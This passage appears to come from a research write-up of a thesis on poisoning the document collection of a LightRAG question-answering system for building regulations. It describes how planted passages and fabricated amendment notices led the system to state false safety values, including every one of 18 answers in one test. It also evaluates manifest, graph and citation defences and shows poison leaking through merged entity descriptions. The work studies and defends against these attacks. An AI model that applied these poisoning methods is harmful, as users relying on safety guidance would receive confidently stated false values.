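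GRAGPoison is also meant for questions that overlap. Of the 143 questions that both attacks could target, only 60 involved an entity that the graph attack also used for another target in the same half. The graph attack succeeded on 9 of those 60, compared with 11 for the other attack, and on 13 of the remaining 83, compared with 20. This fits the idea that shared entities help the graph attack, but the numbers are too small to confirm it. The original study's questions came from paths in the graph and may have overlapped more.

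The model differed too, and the earlier documents were less tightly curated than two official volumes. LightRAG can't be the whole explanation, since Liang and colleagues also reported high success against it, but its settings may matter. In LightRAG's documentation, Guo and colleagues recommend a reranker and the default "mix" mode. The experiment had no reranker and used "hybrid" mode, which searches only through entities and relations. With so many differences at once, the experiment can't show which one reversed the order.

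### Fabricated amendments

He tested claims of recency separately, using three fabricated notices. Each announced that a 2026 amendment had changed one value, much like the false histories in KEPo. The system answered each of the three questions three times on the main index and three times on a larger one that also contained genuine amendment booklets. In all 18 answers, it gave the false value as current and stated that this value had replaced the original.

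| Provision | True value | False value | Answers scored fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel distance in a small block of flats | 4.5 m | 3.5 m | 0 of 6 |
| Width of certain escape stairs | 800 mm | 900 mm | 4 of 6 |
| Height of guarding at roof edges | 1,100 mm | 1,000 mm | 6 of 6 |

None of the 18 answers counted as a successful attack, and the scoring software marked 10 of them fully correct. The answers kept the true value but described it as superseded. For example, an answer on stairs gave 800 mm as the width in the 2019 edition, then reported that the amendment raised it to 900 mm. A reader would use the false value, but software that checks only for the true value can't detect this.

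The roof guarding case is the most worrying because it is the only one of the three in which the false notice made a rule less strict, and every answer to it scored as correct. In a separate test of the text attack on 127 pairs of false values, attacks that loosened a requirement succeeded exactly as often as attacks that tightened it.

Three cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but this attack succeeded 18 out of 18 times, far more often than the other attacks. The system also made mistakes with genuine amendments. On the larger indexes, it answered one of five timing questions by presenting a rule as current before it had come into force. In one version of this mistake, the answer cited the booklet containing the new rule but omitted the date the rule would take effect.

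### Three defences in eight combinations

The defences act at different stages, and He tested every combination of them against the graph attack.

- The manifest filter works on retrieved chunks. A manifest is a list of approved files with a hash of each.
- The graph check compares relations with a table of 145 official values and removes those that contradict it.
- The citation check uses a small language model to test whether the cited evidence supports each sentence of the answer. If it can't confirm a sentence, the system withholds the answer and advises the user to consult the original text.

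The manifest filter gives each chunk a trust score that combines with its relevance:

trust = (file is on the list) + (hash matches) − (chunk cannot be traced to the list).

An official chunk scores 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, and a planted one scores 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, so planted chunks rank too low to reach the model. A second part of the filter marks down chunks that look unusual, such as those that only one search method finds.

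The table shows the outcomes for the 216 answers to attacked questions. The last column gives accuracy on 78 unattacked questions in the same index.

| Defence | Fully correct | Attack succeeded | Otherwise wrong or incomplete | Refused | Accuracy on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 34 | 91 | 0 | 89.7% |
| Manifest filter | 185 | 5 | 26 | 0 | 92.3% |
| Graph check | 97 | 36 | 83 | 0 | 87.2% |
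| Citation check | 10 | 10 | 40 | 156 | 15.4% |
| Manifest filter and graph check | 182 | 4 | 28 | 2 | 91.0% |
| Manifest filter and citation check | 42 | 0 | 8 | 166 | 32.1% |
| Graph check and citation check | 15 | 10 | 43 | 148 | 17.9% |
| All three | 36 | 0 | 8 | 172 | 23.1% |

The manifest filter alone cut the attack success rate from 15.7% to 2.3% and raised accuracy on attacked questions from 42% to 86%. Two later runs, made after corrections to the other defences, gave similar results, with accuracy of 43 to 45% without any defence and 84% with the filter.

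On an unpoisoned index, the filter didn't change accuracy with the setting used here. But accuracy fell by 32 points when the test for unusual chunks used a different kind of graph search, evidently because the test pushed useful official chunks down the ranking. An operator who copies the filter would be safer using the list alone.

The graph check had no measurable effect. It gained six correct answers, but the undefended system's accuracy varied from 39% to 47% between repeats. The table of official values could be applied to only 67 of the 150 questions. The graph attack also relied mostly on false claims about where a rule applies, which can't be refuted with a table of numbers. Removing a relation from the graph also leaves the planted chunk in place.

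### Counting the refusals

Judged by the success rate alone, the citation check looks effective. It cut successful attacks from 34 to 10, a rate of 4.6%, which met the registered target of no more than half the undefended rate. But the success rate has two parts:

success rate = (share of questions answered) × (success rate among the answers given).

| Defence | Share answered | Success rate among answers given | Overall success rate |
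|---|---|---|---|
| None | 216/216 = 100% | 34/216 = 15.7% | 15.7% |
| Citation check | 60/216 = 27.8% | 10/60 = 16.7% | 4.6% |
| Manifest filter | 216/216 = 100% | 5/216 = 2.3% | 2.3% |

With the citation check, the answers users received were about as likely to contain the attacker's value as they were without it. The overall rate of such answers fell because the system refused to answer 156 times.

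The citation check was no better than random refusal at stopping the attack and worse at keeping correct answers. Refusing 156 of the 216 undefended answers at random would have left, on average, 34 × 60/216 = 9.4 successful attacks and 91 × 60/216 = 25.3 correct answers. The check left 10 of each.

This is partly because a planted passage fully supports the false answer the model takes from it. In the runs without the manifest filter, 115 wrong answers passed the check, and 110 of them cited a planted passage. The check also assigned these higher confidence than it assigned correct answers.

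LightRAG's citations made matters worse because they name whole files, so the software had to compare each sentence with many unrelated chunks. In the main run, the software never reported that the evidence contradicted a sentence. It refused only because it couldn't confirm a sentence. A system that cites particular passages might refuse far less often, so the experiment is evidence against this version of the check, not against checking citations in general.

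Refusals can also hide how two defences interact. The manifest filter added 94 correct answers by itself (from 91 to 185), but only 32 when the citation check was already on (from 10 to 42), because the check still withheld good answers after the filter had removed the poison. With both defences on, no attack succeeded and 84% of the answers given were correct, but the system answered only 50 times out of 216. He therefore recommends publishing the refusal rate and clean accuracy beside every attack success rate. None of the defence papers he reviews reports its refusal rate, although some report accuracy figures that indirectly reveal refusals.

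### A missing amendment that still informed answers

A manifest filter, which admits only listed documents, should also block genuine documents that nobody has listed yet. To measure this effect, He added a real 2026 amendment to Approved Document B, the fire safety guidance, and wrote 20 questions that depend on the amendment. The filter was on throughout.

| Amendment | Correct answers, out of 20 |
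|---|---|
| Not in the collection | 3 |
| In the collection but not on the list | 17 |
| In the collection and on the list | 16 |

Leaving the amendment off the list had no measurable effect, since a difference of one question is well within chance. Yet the filter worked as designed and kept every chunk of the unlisted amendment from the model.

To find out how the information had reached the answers, He recorded the full prompts three times for each of the 16 questions where the amendment had distinctive wording. The wording never appeared among the chunks, but it appeared in the descriptions of entities and relations for 14 of the 16 questions. When the amendment wasn't in the collection, the wording appeared nowhere, so it can't have come from the other documents.

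This happens because LightRAG writes the merged descriptions when a document enters the collection, while the filter runs later, when a user asks a question, and checks only chunks. Suppose an operator uses the same kind of filter on the bridge documents, and K1, the false notice that Halvard Engineering's licence has passed to the Coastal Roads Office, isn't on the list. The filter withholds the text of K1, but the model still receives the merged description of Halvard, which includes the false claim.

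That description also draws on A1 and B1, which are both approved. A reader who looks at the chunks in the prompt will find only approved documents and no source for the claim about the Coastal Roads Office.

False claims from the planted passages also reached the prompts through the descriptions. After the manifest filter had removed every planted chunk, five attacks still succeeded, and none of the resulting answers cited a planted passage. He recorded the prompts for two questions on which attacks had succeeded in a later run, again three times each. In all six prompts, the false claim was in the descriptions and not in the chunks. Two questions are too few to show how often this happens, but no answer on the unpoisoned index had ever met the definition of success, so the surviving attacks very likely all worked through the descriptions.

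The genuine amendment passed through the descriptions far more effectively than the poison did. It was decisive in 14 of 20 questions, while only five of the 216 answers to attacked questions still gave the attacker's value. The poison may have had less effect because the official chunks stated the true value and outweighed a conflicting claim in a description. The amendment may have been more effective because it was presented as a replacement for older text.

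If so, a fabricated amendment is the attack most likely to defeat the filter. It would reach the descriptions in the same way as the real one, and when no defence was in place, the model accepted such notices in all 18 answers. This is untested, because the experiment tried the defences only against the graph attack and variations on it.

### Keeping a document out of the graph

The direct remedy, which he recommends, is to check documents against the list before indexing, so that an unapproved document never contributes to a description. He also recommends an authenticated and logged procedure for admitting documents, including official amendments. But checking before indexing introduces the drawback that had seemed absent, because a genuine amendment would have no effect until someone approved it. Until then, the system would do about as well as it did without the amendment, when it gave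 3 correct answers out of 20. In safety guidance, a delay of weeks could leave users with outdated rules.

Once a document is in the graph, withholding its chunks at question time doesn't remove a false clause from the merged descriptions. According to Guo and colleagues, when an operator deletes a document, LightRAG can rebuild the affected entities and relations from model outputs it saved during indexing. Deletion should therefore remove the clause, but the experiment didn't test this on poisoned documents.

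An operator could also withhold every description that lists an unapproved file among its sources. This needs no new extraction, but it has the same weakness as scoring a description by its least trusted source, because one planted mention of an entity would remove everything that approved documents contributed to the entity's description.

### Wrong answers in a confident tone

The experiment gives little reason to think users would notice a poisoned answer because the model sounds less sure. Under the graph attack, accuracy among the answers given to the 150 questions fell from 89.6% to 68.0%, but the share of answers in firm language, with words like "must" and no hedging, fell only from 62.8% to 58.6%. Of the 16 completely wrong answers under attack, 12 (75%) used firm language, compared with 56% of the correct ones. Sixteen answers are too few to show that wrong answers sounded more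 certain, but they clearly didn't sound much less certain.

There was one useful sign. Under attack, 9.4% of correct answers mentioned that the sources disagreed, compared with none on the unpoisoned index.

In a separate test, the model rated its confidence in each answer from 1 to 5, and the text attack targeted half of the 150 questions. The last row of the table covers only the 75 targeted questions. All other rows cover the full 150.

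| Result | Unpoisoned index | Poisoned index |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with the top rating | 95% | 75% |
| Share of top-rated answers that were correct | 91.4% | 61.6% |
| Chance that a correct answer had a higher rating than a wrong one | 65% | 49% |
| Share of top-rated answers to targeted questions that were correct | – | 11.9% |

The third row counts ties as half, so 50% means the ratings contain no information about which answers are correct. The model gave fewer top ratings on the poisoned index, so its ratings partly reflected the conflict. But almost nine in ten of its top-rated answers to targeted questions were wrong or incomplete. A rule that sent only low-confidence answers to a human reviewer would have missed these errors. He recommends that a competent person check every safety-critical value against the official document, however certain the answer sounds.

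### How far the results extend

The manifest listed both official files and none of the planted documents, so the filter only had to apply a list that already separated true from false. The experiment shows that such a list is very useful when an operator has one, but not that an operator could compile one for a collection of web pages, preprints or suppliers' documents, where unlisted sources are often trustworthy and listed ones can contain planted statements.

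The tests with better-informed attackers don't change this. He designed three attacks that assumed knowledge of how the defences worked, and none gained anything against all three defences together. In a defended run, none of the 2,876 chunks that reached the model came from a planted document. But these attackers could change only what their passages contained, while the filter checked whether the file was on the list. They never tried to get a document approved or to alter an official file before the operator recorded its hash. The attack on the citation check was also a single attempt, without the planned revisions to the passage after each failure.

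All the other results come from one version of LightRAG, one model and one small collection in English. He built larger indexes of 70 and 192 documents but ran neither the main attacks nor the defences on them. Adding official documents could supply more evidence against a false value, or it could add old editions that the model confuses with current ones.

One person also wrote the questions, chose the false values and analysed the results. Registering the plan in advance reduces the risk of selective reporting, and scores from another company's language model matched those of the scoring software on 50 of 58 answers that required an explanation. Neither safeguard tests whether the questions resemble those that architects and builders ask. The thesis notes that its author may have favoured clearly stated provisions, which would make the system look more accurate on unaltered documents and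 the attacks look more successful.

The tests of the missing amendment, the recorded prompts and the confidence ratings were run in a second round in early November, after the main results were known. Their designs were written down beforehand, but they were not registered. The finding about merged descriptions still depends least on statistics, because the recorded prompts contain the withheld document's wording. How often this happens in larger collections, and in Microsoft GraphRAG, has not been measured.
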